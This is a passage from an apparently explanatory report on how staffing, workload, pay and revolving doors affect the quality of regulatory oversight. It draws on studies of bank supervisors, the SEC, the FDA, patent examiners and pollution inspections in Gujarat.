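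Haldane and Madouros blamed the failure on complexity. The first international agreement on bank capital in 1988 was 30 pages long. It sorted loans and other assets into five classes of risk, and a supervisor could work out with pen and paper how much of its own money a bank needed to hold against losses. The 2004 version ran to 347 pages and encouraged banks to use their own models of risk. For a large bank, the number of calculations rose from single figures to several million. British banks' regulatory returns, which could have around 150 entries in 1974, grew to more than 7,500. The number of entries for each bank therefore grew fifty-fold, about as fast as the number of staff who had to read them.

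On this account, the new supervisors spent their time checking many small risks against detailed rules and overlooked the few that could destroy a bank. The rules were also a poor guide to which banks were weak. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the official measure of capital, which weights each asset by its estimated risk, was not significantly lower at those 37 banks than at the others. A cruder measure, capital as a share of all assets, was 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

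The result did not hold among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, where only the risk-weighted measure predicted failure. Simple rules may work better only for banks too complicated to model well. Alternatively, because American banks already had to meet a limit on the crude measure, they may have taken risks that it could not detect.

The speech recommends fewer supervisors, "perhaps far fewer", with much more experience and a shorter rulebook. A full cycle from one financial crisis to the next can last 20 to 30 years, which is longer than most supervisors have been in the job, and rapid hiring lowers their average experience further. But a lower average does not by itself mean the agency has less expertise. If an agency with 50 supervisors who have 15 years' experience each hires 50 beginners, average experience halves, but the original 50 know as much as before. Hiring does harm if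 training the beginners takes up the veterans' time, or if beginners make decisions that veterans used to make. Haldane and Madouros tested how well simple and complex rules predicted bank failures, but not whether banks with more supervisors, or more experienced ones, were less likely to fail.

### Why more staff and more trouble go together

In both countries, governments hired supervisors because things had gone wrong. Two of the agencies counted in the 1935 US total were created in response to the Great Depression, and Haldane and Madouros describe further growth after each later crisis. Economists call this reverse causation, because the trouble led to the hiring.

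Suppose an agency has 100 examiners and ten banks fail in a normal year. Lending becomes reckless, and 50 banks would fail next year if nothing changed. The agency sees this coming and doubles its staff, and 40 banks fail. Someone who had only the records, in which staff doubled and failures quadrupled, might conclude that examiners cause bank failures, even though the new examiners saved ten banks.

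Staffing ratios can also mislead when workload changes. Britain had about 37 times as many regulators per finance worker in 2011 as in 1980, but far fewer per calculation behind a large bank's capital requirement. People remember the first ratio. *Let's end the government monopoly of financial regulation*, an opinion article in City AM, extended it to joke that by about 2070 regulators would outnumber finance workers.

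Simple comparisons can understate or overstate how much extra staff speed up drug reviews. Companies pay a fee for each application, so when they submit more drugs, the FDA has more money for staff but also more to review, which hides part of the effect of the extra staff. The deadlines came in with the fees, so a simple comparison would attribute the whole gain in speed to the new staff. The work also seems to have become harder. In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues found that, after allowing for staffing and deadlines, a priority drug's chance of approval in any given month fell by about 3.5 percent with each later year of submission.

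Even the count of later harm depends on how hard people look for it. In Canada, the share of new drugs that were later withdrawn did not change across the four five-year periods from 1990 to 2009, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. But annual reports of adverse reactions rose by 799 percent between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by only 107 percent. The withdrawal figures can't show whether newer drugs were harming more people or doctors and companies had become much better at reporting harm.

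## Experiments and sudden changes in the number of inspectors

Natural experiments show more clearly what overseers achieve than long-run staff totals do. One began in September 1983, when the office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas.

### The office that moved to Dallas

American savings banks, or savings and loan associations, mostly lent people money to buy homes. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, each with its own staff. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, explain that Texas had wanted the regional office since the 1950s, and that Arkansas's members of Congress kept it in Little Rock until their influence faded. The official reason for moving it to Dallas was that Dallas had a major airport and was easier to reach. A federal auditor surveyed the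 region's savings banks and found that they did not clearly favour or oppose the move. So the move was not a response to those banks becoming riskier or safer.

The move was hasty and the relocation packages were small, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Almost all of the eleven who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two worked in the field, and they split nearly 500 savings banks between them. A few years later, a supervisor normally handled at most three. The region also had examiners, who checked the books for technical compliance but could not demand changes. Fewer of them left, but the number of examinations per savings bank fell by 28 percent, and many now lasted less than a day.

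Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's roughly 170 federally chartered savings banks with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same federal rules. They tracked commercial property loans, construction loans and investments in subsidiaries, most of which Congress had only recently allowed savings banks to make. Before the move, the share of assets in these risky investments followed the same trend inside and outside the district. Afterwards it rose sharply inside the district, and by the end of 1985 the extra risky investments came to about 7 percent of assets. The district's savings banks also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than the others. Their reported capital improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, it fell by about 1 percent of assets, when official capital averaged only about 3.5 percent.

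In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The build-up of extra risk stopped when the visiting staff arrived. This is evidence that the number of overseers matters even when they have no inside knowledge of the local banks. The resignations alone could not have shown this, because they removed people and experience at the same time.

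Oil prices were falling in these years, and Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. But savings banks in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, did not change their behaviour, though a regional slump would probably have affected them too.

The effect on failures is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 extra failures, by measuring how strongly risky assets predicted failure in other districts and applying the result to the extra risk in this one. They put the cost to the government's insurance fund at $5.4 billion, or about $146 million for each person who resigned. Their evidence on the cost of each failure is more direct. In the published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021),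 they attribute the higher costs to more bad assets and longer delays in closing insolvent institutions. The district's failed savings banks were about three times as likely as failed ones elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed.

This was a single, extreme event. Supervision nearly vanished for two years, just after the government had let savings banks into unfamiliar and risky markets. It is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an agency loses one supervisor in ten. It does fit the prediction about default rules. Savings banks did not need a supervisor's permission to make a loan, so the shortage led to hidden risk instead of a queue.

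Less drastic changes can matter too. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied banks after a US regulator closed the field offices that supervised them. The banks still had a supervisor, but it was further away. They paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place.

### Big banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose borders have not changed since 1913, and a regional Reserve Bank supervises the banking groups based in each. At the end of 2014, the largest group in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A group with $20 billion could therefore be among the most important in St Louis but minor in New York.

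Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used this accident of geography. Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 showed that roughly the top five groups in each district received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict. They matched each top group with two similar groups that ranked lower in their own districts, and compared them over the period 1991 to 2014.

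The share of troubled loans was about a quarter lower at the top groups than at their matches, although this difference was only weakly significant. The top groups also had earnings that varied about 40 percent less. They were about as profitable as their matches and grew no more slowly, so the extra supervision does not seem to have made them overly cautious. Most of the benefit came in downturns. The two sets of banks looked much alike in good years, so someone who studied only those years might have concluded that the additional hours were wasted.

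The largest bank in a region may have other advantages, such as loyal depositors or the pick of local borrowers. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other advantages of this kind. The giant banks dropped out of the comparison because no lower-ranked bank elsewhere resembled them. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, so the results don't directly cover the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Failures were also too rare in the sample to compare.

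Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used Federal Reserve time records for about 770 banking groups from 1998 to 2014 to estimate what additional hours achieve. A simple comparison showed almost no effect, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already worry them. The economists therefore used three sources of variation in hours that were unrelated to a bank's own condition. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more. Supervisors may examine smaller banks in good condition only every other year, so hours at those banks rise and fall on a schedule. Top-ranked banks also receive extra attention.

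When they used all three, they found that doubling the hours spent on a bank reduced its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 5.3 percent. For banks already rated 3 or worse, the reduction was about 8 points. Severe stress meant failure or a rating of 4 or 5. Supervisors assign those ratings themselves, so the measure is not fully independent of the people it is meant to assess. Doubling the hours also reduced the chance of very low profits, which supervisors do not decide, by about 2 points from a base of 10 percent.

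The estimate for outright failure shows why the figures shouldn't be taken too literally. It implies that doubling supervision would cut the chance of failure by about one percentage point, but only 0.5 percent of banks fail in an average year, and a probability cannot fall below zero. The estimate describes the effect of small changes around existing hours and is unreliable for a change as large as a doubling.

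Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate that a bank 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more supervisory hours to be equally safe, so a bank twice as large needs roughly 50 percent more. A fixed ratio of supervisors to assets would therefore make large banks safer than small ones. Supervisors may want that because the failure of a large bank does more harm, but small banks would be riskier as a result. After the 2007–2009 crisis, the Federal Reserve expanded its supervisory staff by about half and roughly halved the share of staff time spent on smaller banks. The study found that this shift reduced risk at large banks by less than it increased risk at small ones.

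The expansion also came late. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the staffing of 2014 had been in place in 2007. That would have helped, but by this estimate understaffing does not explain most of the crisis. The calculation assumes that an hour of a new recruit's work is as useful as an hour of a veteran's. Haldane and Madouros, who wanted fewer and more experienced supervisors, would dispute that assumption.

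### One bank, two supervisors

Some US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treat the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. When federal supervisors were in charge, banks also reported worse assets and higher capital, which suggests they admitted problems they had been able to ignore.

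This is strong evidence that supervisors differ in toughness, but weaker evidence about why. A state's supervisors could be lenient because they have too few people, because they worry about the local economy, or because they hope to work for the banks. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap was related to how much weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, "to some extent", to differences in resources. They found no support for the revolving door explanation. Kandrac and Schlusche note that the study found no link between leniency and the number of examiners, so the resources that mattered may have been something else, such as training or pay.

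States whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure, and their banks repaid less of the government assistance they had received. But the schedule did not assign banks to lenient or strict states at random, so something else, such as a weak state economy, might explain both the leniency and the failures.

State officials disputed the findings. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the economists comments on an early version of the study. *Sumit Agarwal*, a press article about the study, reports that state regulators objected to some of the data and complained that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the agencies the study had found tougher. It also reports that the Federal Reserve made 76 percent of the downgrades at the state banks it oversaw, while the other federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit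 Insurance Corporation, made 65 percent at its own.

### When the SEC is busy

An agency can also become short of staff without losing anyone, if its work suddenly increases. SEC staff read companies' annual reports and send comment letters asking for explanations or corrections. US law requires them to review each company at least once every three years. They must also review the documents for stock market flotations and takeovers, whose timing they cannot predict. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, argue that a surge in these deals leaves staff less time for annual reports and makes their letters about them worse. A company that files a routine report during a surge did nothing to cause it, so comparing letters written during surges with those written at other times is better than comparing busy agencies with quiet ones.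 But deals come in waves when markets are booming, and companies may write different kinds of reports then.

The SEC also has a predictable busy season, because more than 70 percent of companies end their financial year in December. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (2020) found that in busy periods the agency sent fewer letters and took longer over them, but concentrated on the most serious cases. It found no evidence that the agency missed more of the serious problems. This is a sensible way to handle a shortage of staff, and it means that a fall in the number of letters can exaggerate the harm from the shortage. The finding is less reassuring about unexpected surges in work, and researchers can count only the missed problems that later came to light.

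The SEC's enforcement offices seem to cope less well. When a company corrects its published accounts, the SEC may investigate whether the original errors were deliberate. Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, examined a comprehensive set of the offices' investigations and found that an office with a larger backlog was less likely to open one of this kind. An earlier version of the study (Bonsall et al., 2019) found that investigations were materially less likely after several kinds of event that commonly trigger them. *The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (2021), a summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that SEC officials had often blamed a decline in enforcement on being too busy.

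New York Law Journal's *The Importance of Private Securities Litigation* reports that the SEC's backlog most affected the cases with the largest losses to shareholders, not the least important ones. The law firm behind the article sues companies on behalf of shareholders, so it has an interest in showing that the SEC cannot manage alone. The finding is still plausible, because large cases probably take the most work and overworked staff might put them off.

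Unlike the move to Dallas, backlogs are not accidents. An office with slow or cautious managers may accumulate old cases and open fewer new ones, even if it has plenty of staff. Companies can also correct their accounts after an honest mistake, so some of the investigations that never happened would have found no fraud. The study shows that busy offices investigate less, but it is harder to say how much fraud they miss as a result.

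### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The most direct test of inspection numbers is a trial of 960 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which raised inspections of a randomly chosen group of plants to the minimum frequency its own rules prescribed, about doubling the rate. Because the group was chosen at random, it should have polluted as much as the other plants at the start.

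Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, so the trial succeeded by the measures that agencies usually report. But compliance rose only slightly, and the regulator became no more likely to identify extreme polluters, meaning plants that exceeded the standard several times over. If citations doubled while plants barely changed their behaviour, an ordinary citation cannot have been much of a deterrent.

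Duflo and colleagues' main explanation is poor targeting. The regulator normally chooses which plants to visit. It inspects half of them less than once a year, but may inspect those it expects to be the dirtiest ten times. The trial assigned its extra inspections at random, so many went to plants that the regulator had good reason to ignore. Using a model based on the trial, they estimate that an inspection the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. If 100 chosen inspections prevent 300 tonnes of pollution, another 100 random ones would prevent only 100 tonnes, so doubling the number of inspections would increase the benefit by just a third.

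The trial therefore does not show that hiring inspectors is useless, because an agency would not send new staff out at random. But it would already have visited the plants it suspected most, so the next ones on its list would be less promising. The regulator's information was also poor, and the model implied that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An agency can therefore choose between paying for more visits and learning more about which plants to visit. A separate 2013 trial by Duflo and her colleagues, also in Gujarat, tried to improve the information by changing the incentives of the private auditors who measured the pollution.

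The results from Gujarat and Little Rock are compatible. The savings banks went from regular supervision to almost none, and the supervisors they lost could press a bank's directors to change course. The Indian plants went from few inspections to somewhat more, and most plants faced weak consequences. Deterrence theory predicts a large effect for the banks and a small one for the plants. Averaging the two results and expecting a medium effect everywhere would be a mistake.

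### Staff losses at the FDA

The FDA lost many staff in 2025 as part of the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal government. According to *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025), the drug centre had a net loss of 1,093 people in the fiscal year, after gaining 259 the year before. The centre that handles vaccines and other biological products lost 224.

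The average drug review did not lengthen by anything like the three years that Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's estimate from older data would predict for a loss of that size at the drug centre. Zachary Brennan of Endpoints News looked at all 53 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved in 2025 and found that reviewers had met nearly all of their deadlines, according to The FDA Group. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* reports that a senior FDA official put the drug centre's record at 96 percent. In its own performance report, the FDA says it met or exceeded eight of its ten review goals for the fiscal year.

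There are several possible reasons. A standard review takes ten months, so the agency had begun many of the 2025 reviews before the departures. Some of the people who left may not have worked on reviews. Managers may also have prioritized the reviews that had deadlines, because the agency's fee income depends on those reviews, and let other tasks fall behind.

Brennan's method could also miss some delays, because it covers only drugs that the FDA approved and leaves out any application that was past its deadline and still waiting at the end of the year. In a less encouraging analysis, the investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that missed deadlines rose to 11 percent in the third quarter of 2025, from an average of 4 percent, while the approval rate fell to 73 percent from about 87 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. That could be one bad quarter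 in a good year overall, or the start of a decline.

Meeting deadlines isn't evidence that the reviews were careful, and harm from careless reviews would be hard to detect. In Carpenter's corrected data, about 5 percent of drugs approved away from a deadline later had a severe safety problem. At that rate, a year with 53 approvals would produce two or three such drugs. If the departures doubled the risk, there would be about five, but even if they had no effect, roughly one year in eight would have five or more by chance. Researchers would need to combine several years of approvals and then wait for the problems to emerge.

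Other effects could take even longer to appear. FDA staff advise companies on trial design, and a drug typically takes about eight years to go from its first human trial to approval, so poor advice in 2025 might lead to weak applications in the early 2030s. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* cites a ProPublica analysis that counted more than 1,000 regulators and safety inspectors among those who had left the health department. Fewer factory inspections could let a contaminated product go unnoticed, though they would not delay any approval that year.

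### Planned cuts at the Federal Reserve

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that the supervision division would shrink from an authorised 500 employees to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). She hoped to do this mainly through retirements, ordinary departures and voluntary buyouts, Banking Dive reports. This approach lets staff, rather than managers, decide who goes. Those with the best offers from banks have the most reason to leave, as Bond and Glode's model predicts. Former regulators warned that the cuts could make the division less efficient, according to Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*.

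The 500 people work for the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. The regional Reserve Banks do most day-to-day supervision, and their staff are not included in this figure, so a 30 percent cut to the division does not mean 30 percent fewer examiners. If examiners' hours did fall by 30 percent, a rough reading of Eisenbach and colleagues suggests that a typical bank's chance of severe stress in the next year would rise by about one percentage point. Their data contain no comparable estimate for the Washington staff who write guidance and coordinate the regions.

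If American banks take more risk in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much the cuts in supervisors contributed, because the rules are being loosened at the same time. In a November 2025 letter to the Federal Reserve's chair, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that regulators were also reducing capital requirements and weakening stress tests. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. The Little Rock case was easier to interpret because the rules were the same everywhere, which made supervision the obvious explanation.

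The harm could also stay hidden for a long time. The savings banks near Dallas began to take more risk within months of the 1983 move, but Kandrac and Schlusche had to follow them until 1990 to count the failures. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer supervision made the most difference in downturns. A few calm years after 2026 would therefore be little evidence that no harm had been done. Risky lending and thin capital would be earlier warnings, as long as someone still had time to check the reported figures.

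Another part of the overhaul may give researchers a cleaner test. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) reports that Bowman completed a reorganisation of the division in June, and in October she announced that supervision would be split into five regions, each under a single leader. Larger regions could help even out workload differences between the twelve districts, which Eisenbach and colleagues blamed for some avoidable distress. But a bank that ranks third in its district might rank tenth in a larger region and lose the extra attention that came with its rank. If such banks then become riskier than similar ones that kept their rank, the change in supervision would be a likely cause.

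## What pay and career records show about expertise and revolving doors

Studies of inspection hours mostly treat overseers as interchangeable. Pay and career records help show what those studies leave out, such as how skilled overseers are, how long they stay, and whether hoping for an industry job makes them more lenient or stricter.

### The pay gap in finance

In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, Philippon and Reshef (2012) found that American finance paid about as well as other private industries between 1950 and 1980, and better after that. By 2006 finance workers earned about 50 percent more than workers elsewhere with the same education. Top executives in finance earned 250 percent more than executives in other industries.

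Philippon and Reshef concluded that regulators had been unable to attract and keep highly skilled financial workers. In 1980 finance executives earned 10 times as much as the best-paid career regulators, and by 2005 they earned over 60 times as much.

Few bank examiners are choosing between their agency and running a bank, so the 50 percent premium is a better guide than the ratio to what an ordinary examiner could gain by leaving. But even the premium overstates the temptation, because pay in finance is riskier than elsewhere. Philippon and Reshef estimate that a worker who dislikes risk would value the premium at only 20 to 30 percent. Government jobs are usually steadier than other jobs outside finance, so the premium is probably worth even less to an examiner.

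The pay gap also grows over a career. In 1991–2005, young men in finance started out earning about 9 percent more than similar men in other industries, and their pay then rose about 2.5 percentage points a year faster. After five years, they would have been earning over 20 percent more. An agency that matched typical private pay could therefore still recruit good graduates, but would struggle to keep them once they had learned the job.

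*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses CVs from a professional networking site to follow the careers of more than 35,000 current and former staff of US federal and state bank regulators. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 percent of those who entered regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best-educated regulators tended to leave soonest.

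Some of the decline may come from the data, because people who spent a year at an agency in 1988 may have left it off a CV they posted two decades later. That would make the older group seem to have stayed longer than it did. The 2008 recruits also started work during a financial crisis, and banks then needed people who understood the new rules. Cochrane (2014), an economist blogging about the study, read one of its charts as showing that about 10 percent of the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, twice the rate before the crisis.

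Lucca and colleagues also used the timing of moves to test why banks hire regulators. Banks should hire more regulators when enforcement is slack if they are rewarding leniency, but when enforcement is intense if they want people who know how to satisfy a strict regulator. Data from different states fit the second explanation, since more regulators left for industry during intense enforcement, although even more people joined the regulators. The test is indirect because it shows when regulators moved but not how they had treated the banks that hired them.

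### Lawyers who join the other side

SEC cases can be studied more closely because court records name the lawyers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had left for private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere. The SEC settles 93 percent of such cases, so counting victories would reveal little. The researchers looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer brought in criminal prosecutors and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

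In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more than their colleagues. They had about the same record on criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. Their records would have been weaker if lawyers went easy on companies to win jobs. The toughest lawyers were those who went to firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

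This fits Che's schooling effect. But specialist firms often negotiate with SEC lawyers and may just know which ones are good. deHaan and colleagues controlled for lawyers' education, experience and likelihood of leaving, and the result held. They add that policymakers need not distinguish effort from ability, since the lawyers were tough either way. The distinction matters for a ban on such moves, though, because a ban would reduce these lawyers' effort only if the prospect of a job had raised it.

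There were some signs of favouritism. Lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both cases, a lawyer's connections might be worth more than skill in court.

A larger worry is that the study covers only what happens after the SEC files charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could drop an investigation before anyone outside the agency knew of it, and the SEC does not publish data on those it investigates but never charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation.

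Platt, writing in ProMarket, found that the door between the SEC and law firms that sue companies for shareholders "does not revolve". This is also odd if employers want only skill, because those firms need much the same expertise as firms that defend companies, and the work can pay just as well. SEC lawyers may have come to see defending companies as the natural next step, or the defence firms may be hiring them for something besides their knowledge of the law.

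The evidence on federal prosecutors is less reassuring than the evidence on SEC lawyers. In *From Prosecutor to Partner*, Miller and Curry (2026) compared prosecutors who later left for private practice with those who stayed in government. Those who left were more lenient towards corporate defendants, most clearly when a big law firm was involved. Miller and Curry suggest that prosecutors can be lenient with companies while pursuing individual executives hard, because a negotiated settlement with a company shows a future employer the judgment it wants. That would explain why SEC lawyers with the same ambitions were more willing to charge chief executives, but not why they also collected more money.

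### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there make so many decisions that researchers can compare how one examiner treats different applicants, though patents are not a safety matter. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. Inventors usually apply through a law firm, and those firms like to hire former examiners. After two years at the agency, an examiner typically makes $75,000 to $104,000 in current pay. One with a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000.

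Examiners who left for such firms had granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. Examiners approve 63 percent of applications on average, so this would raise a future employer's success rate to between 71 and 75 percent. The result held when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner only with their own record at other firms, and accounted for some firms submitting better applications to all examiners.

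Examiners might still approve a firm's applications and want to work there because they honestly think well of it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tried to rule this out in several ways. The agency assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from a favourite firm. They also looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did, since an examiner who wanted to live there might have hoped to work for any of them. These firms also got 6 to 11 percent more patents.

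Another test used the location of the examiners' universities. Examiners who left often took jobs near where they had studied, and while at the agency they had been more generous to firms in that area. Examiners who stayed did not favour firms near their own universities. The examiners had chosen their universities before they judged any applications, so the favouritism could not have caused their ties to the area. The bias towards future employers was also weaker in recession years, when firms were hiring few examiners.

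The extra patents seem to have been worse. Other patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, and we'd expect the opposite if the firms had earned their approvals with better inventions.

All of this can happen without a secret deal. The cover sheet on each letter lists the examiner and the law firm, so a firm knows who has been helpful. Supervisors have their own cases to finish and mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little review.

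The effect on the whole agency is small. Examiners who later joined firms decided only 7 percent of the applications, and their approval rate was about 4.5 percentage points higher than their colleagues'. Even if job hopes explained that entire difference, they would raise the agency's approval rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. But this estimate leaves out examiners who were lenient in the hope of a job and never got one.

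### Officials who turn down pay rises

Studies of job moves miss officials who hoped for an industry job but never took one. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a way to detect such hopes while officials are still in government. US law bars senior officials, for a year after they leave, from contacting their former agency on behalf of anyone else or representing foreign governments and similar bodies. The restrictions apply only above a certain basic salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official earning $171,000 who accepts a $5,000 rise therefore becomes less useful to a future employer.

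Payroll records for 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 show that salaries at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, clustered just below the level that triggers restrictions on jobs after government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of regulators at these agencies respond to the lure of outside jobs, each giving up about $6,400 a year in pay. These agencies had broader powers than others and dealt with higher-paying industries.

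SEC staff were exempt from the limit until 2013. POGO's *SEC to Close Revolving Door Loophole* describes how the exemption let certain employees lobby the agency as soon as they had left. SEC salaries clustered below the limit only after the exemption ended, so the restriction, rather than a quirk of the pay scale, very probably caused the clustering. People in the cluster were some of the agencies' better performers. They had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, but began to accept fewer as they neared the limit.

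They also seem to have been more lenient. After the limit took effect at the SEC, lawyers above it brought more enforcement actions than before, relative to lawyers below it. This is better evidence than comparing people who left with people who stayed, because the rule changed the value of an outside job for lawyers still at the agency. But the lawyers above the limit were senior, so any other change for senior staff at that time could also have affected the result. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also report that agencies with the salary clusters issued fewer rules and required less paperwork. That is much weaker evidence, because agencies do different jobs and some have fewer rules to write.

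This result and deHaan and colleagues' finding that ambitious SEC lawyers were tough could both be true. Their study measured how hard lawyers pressed cases that the SEC had already filed, while this one counted how many actions lawyers brought. A lawyer looking for a private job might start fewer cases and fight those few harder.

### How much the limits achieve

Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that tightening the limits would make little difference. Extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent. A summary in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* puts that increase at almost 3 percent, so the exact numbers depend on the version of the model, but all are small.

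One reason is that officials can keep their pay below the threshold, and a longer ban would give them more reason to do so. The ban also leaves them free to take the job. For a year, a former SEC lawyer is barred from writing to the agency or attending meetings with it, but can tell colleagues what to write and how to prepare.

Congressional aides react to a similar rule in the same way. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that they kept their salaries below the level at which a 2007 law would have barred them from lobbying their former employers for a year.

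Critics of such limits worry more about recruitment, and evidence from elected politicians gives this worry some support. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2025) examines US states that restricted what legislators could do after leaving office. Fewer new candidates stood for election there, and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. A state legislator's career is unlike a bank examiner's, so this shows only that such laws can deter people. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the most favouritism, warned against using their results to argue for a ban, because examiners may work much harder if they hope for a good job afterwards.

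### What companies get for their money

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives or directors between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose by 0.6 percent on average when a firm announced such an appointment, so investors expected some benefit, which could have been better management or gentler treatment by regulators.

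The firms became safer. Share-price swings specific to each firm fell by about 7.5 percent of their average level in the following quarter. The firms also borrowed less and paid lower dividends. They showed no similar changes after hiring executives with no regulatory background, or people from an agency that did not regulate them. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines or fewer enforcement actions in the two years before or after an appointment.

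It is less clear that the new executives caused the improvement. A bank under pressure from its supervisor might cut its risks and hire a former supervisor as part of the same plan, and Shive and Forster think this may be common. Their measure of enforcement also covers only what agencies make public, while bank supervisors deliver most criticism in confidence. They conclude only that if firms are buying favours, they are not doing so flagrantly.

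A much larger survey suggests that the average may hide a minority of bad cases. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) maps former officials in top corporate jobs across the US economy. In an earlier version, Emery and Faccio reported that one public company in three employed a former regulator. Hiring one did not reduce fines for most companies, but those more prone to cheating, where leniency would do the most harm, received fewer fines afterwards.

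### Overseers who come from industry

Fewer studies cover people who move the other way, from industry to an agency. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, though they had only 195 observations.

SEC staff who review company accounts seem to be affected by where they used to work. Matthew Kubic, Rafael Silva and Sara Toynbee found that reviewers who came from an accounting firm were less likely to detect errors in accounts that the firm had audited. Toynbee says in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that this happened even when the reviewer had nothing to gain. The bias faded after several years at the agency, so it looks more like trust in former colleagues than a bid for a job. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* says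 the findings might justify a cooling-off period for new recruits. An agency could also give the file to someone else, which is easy in accounting because there are several large firms, but harder in AI, where a few companies supply most of the experts.

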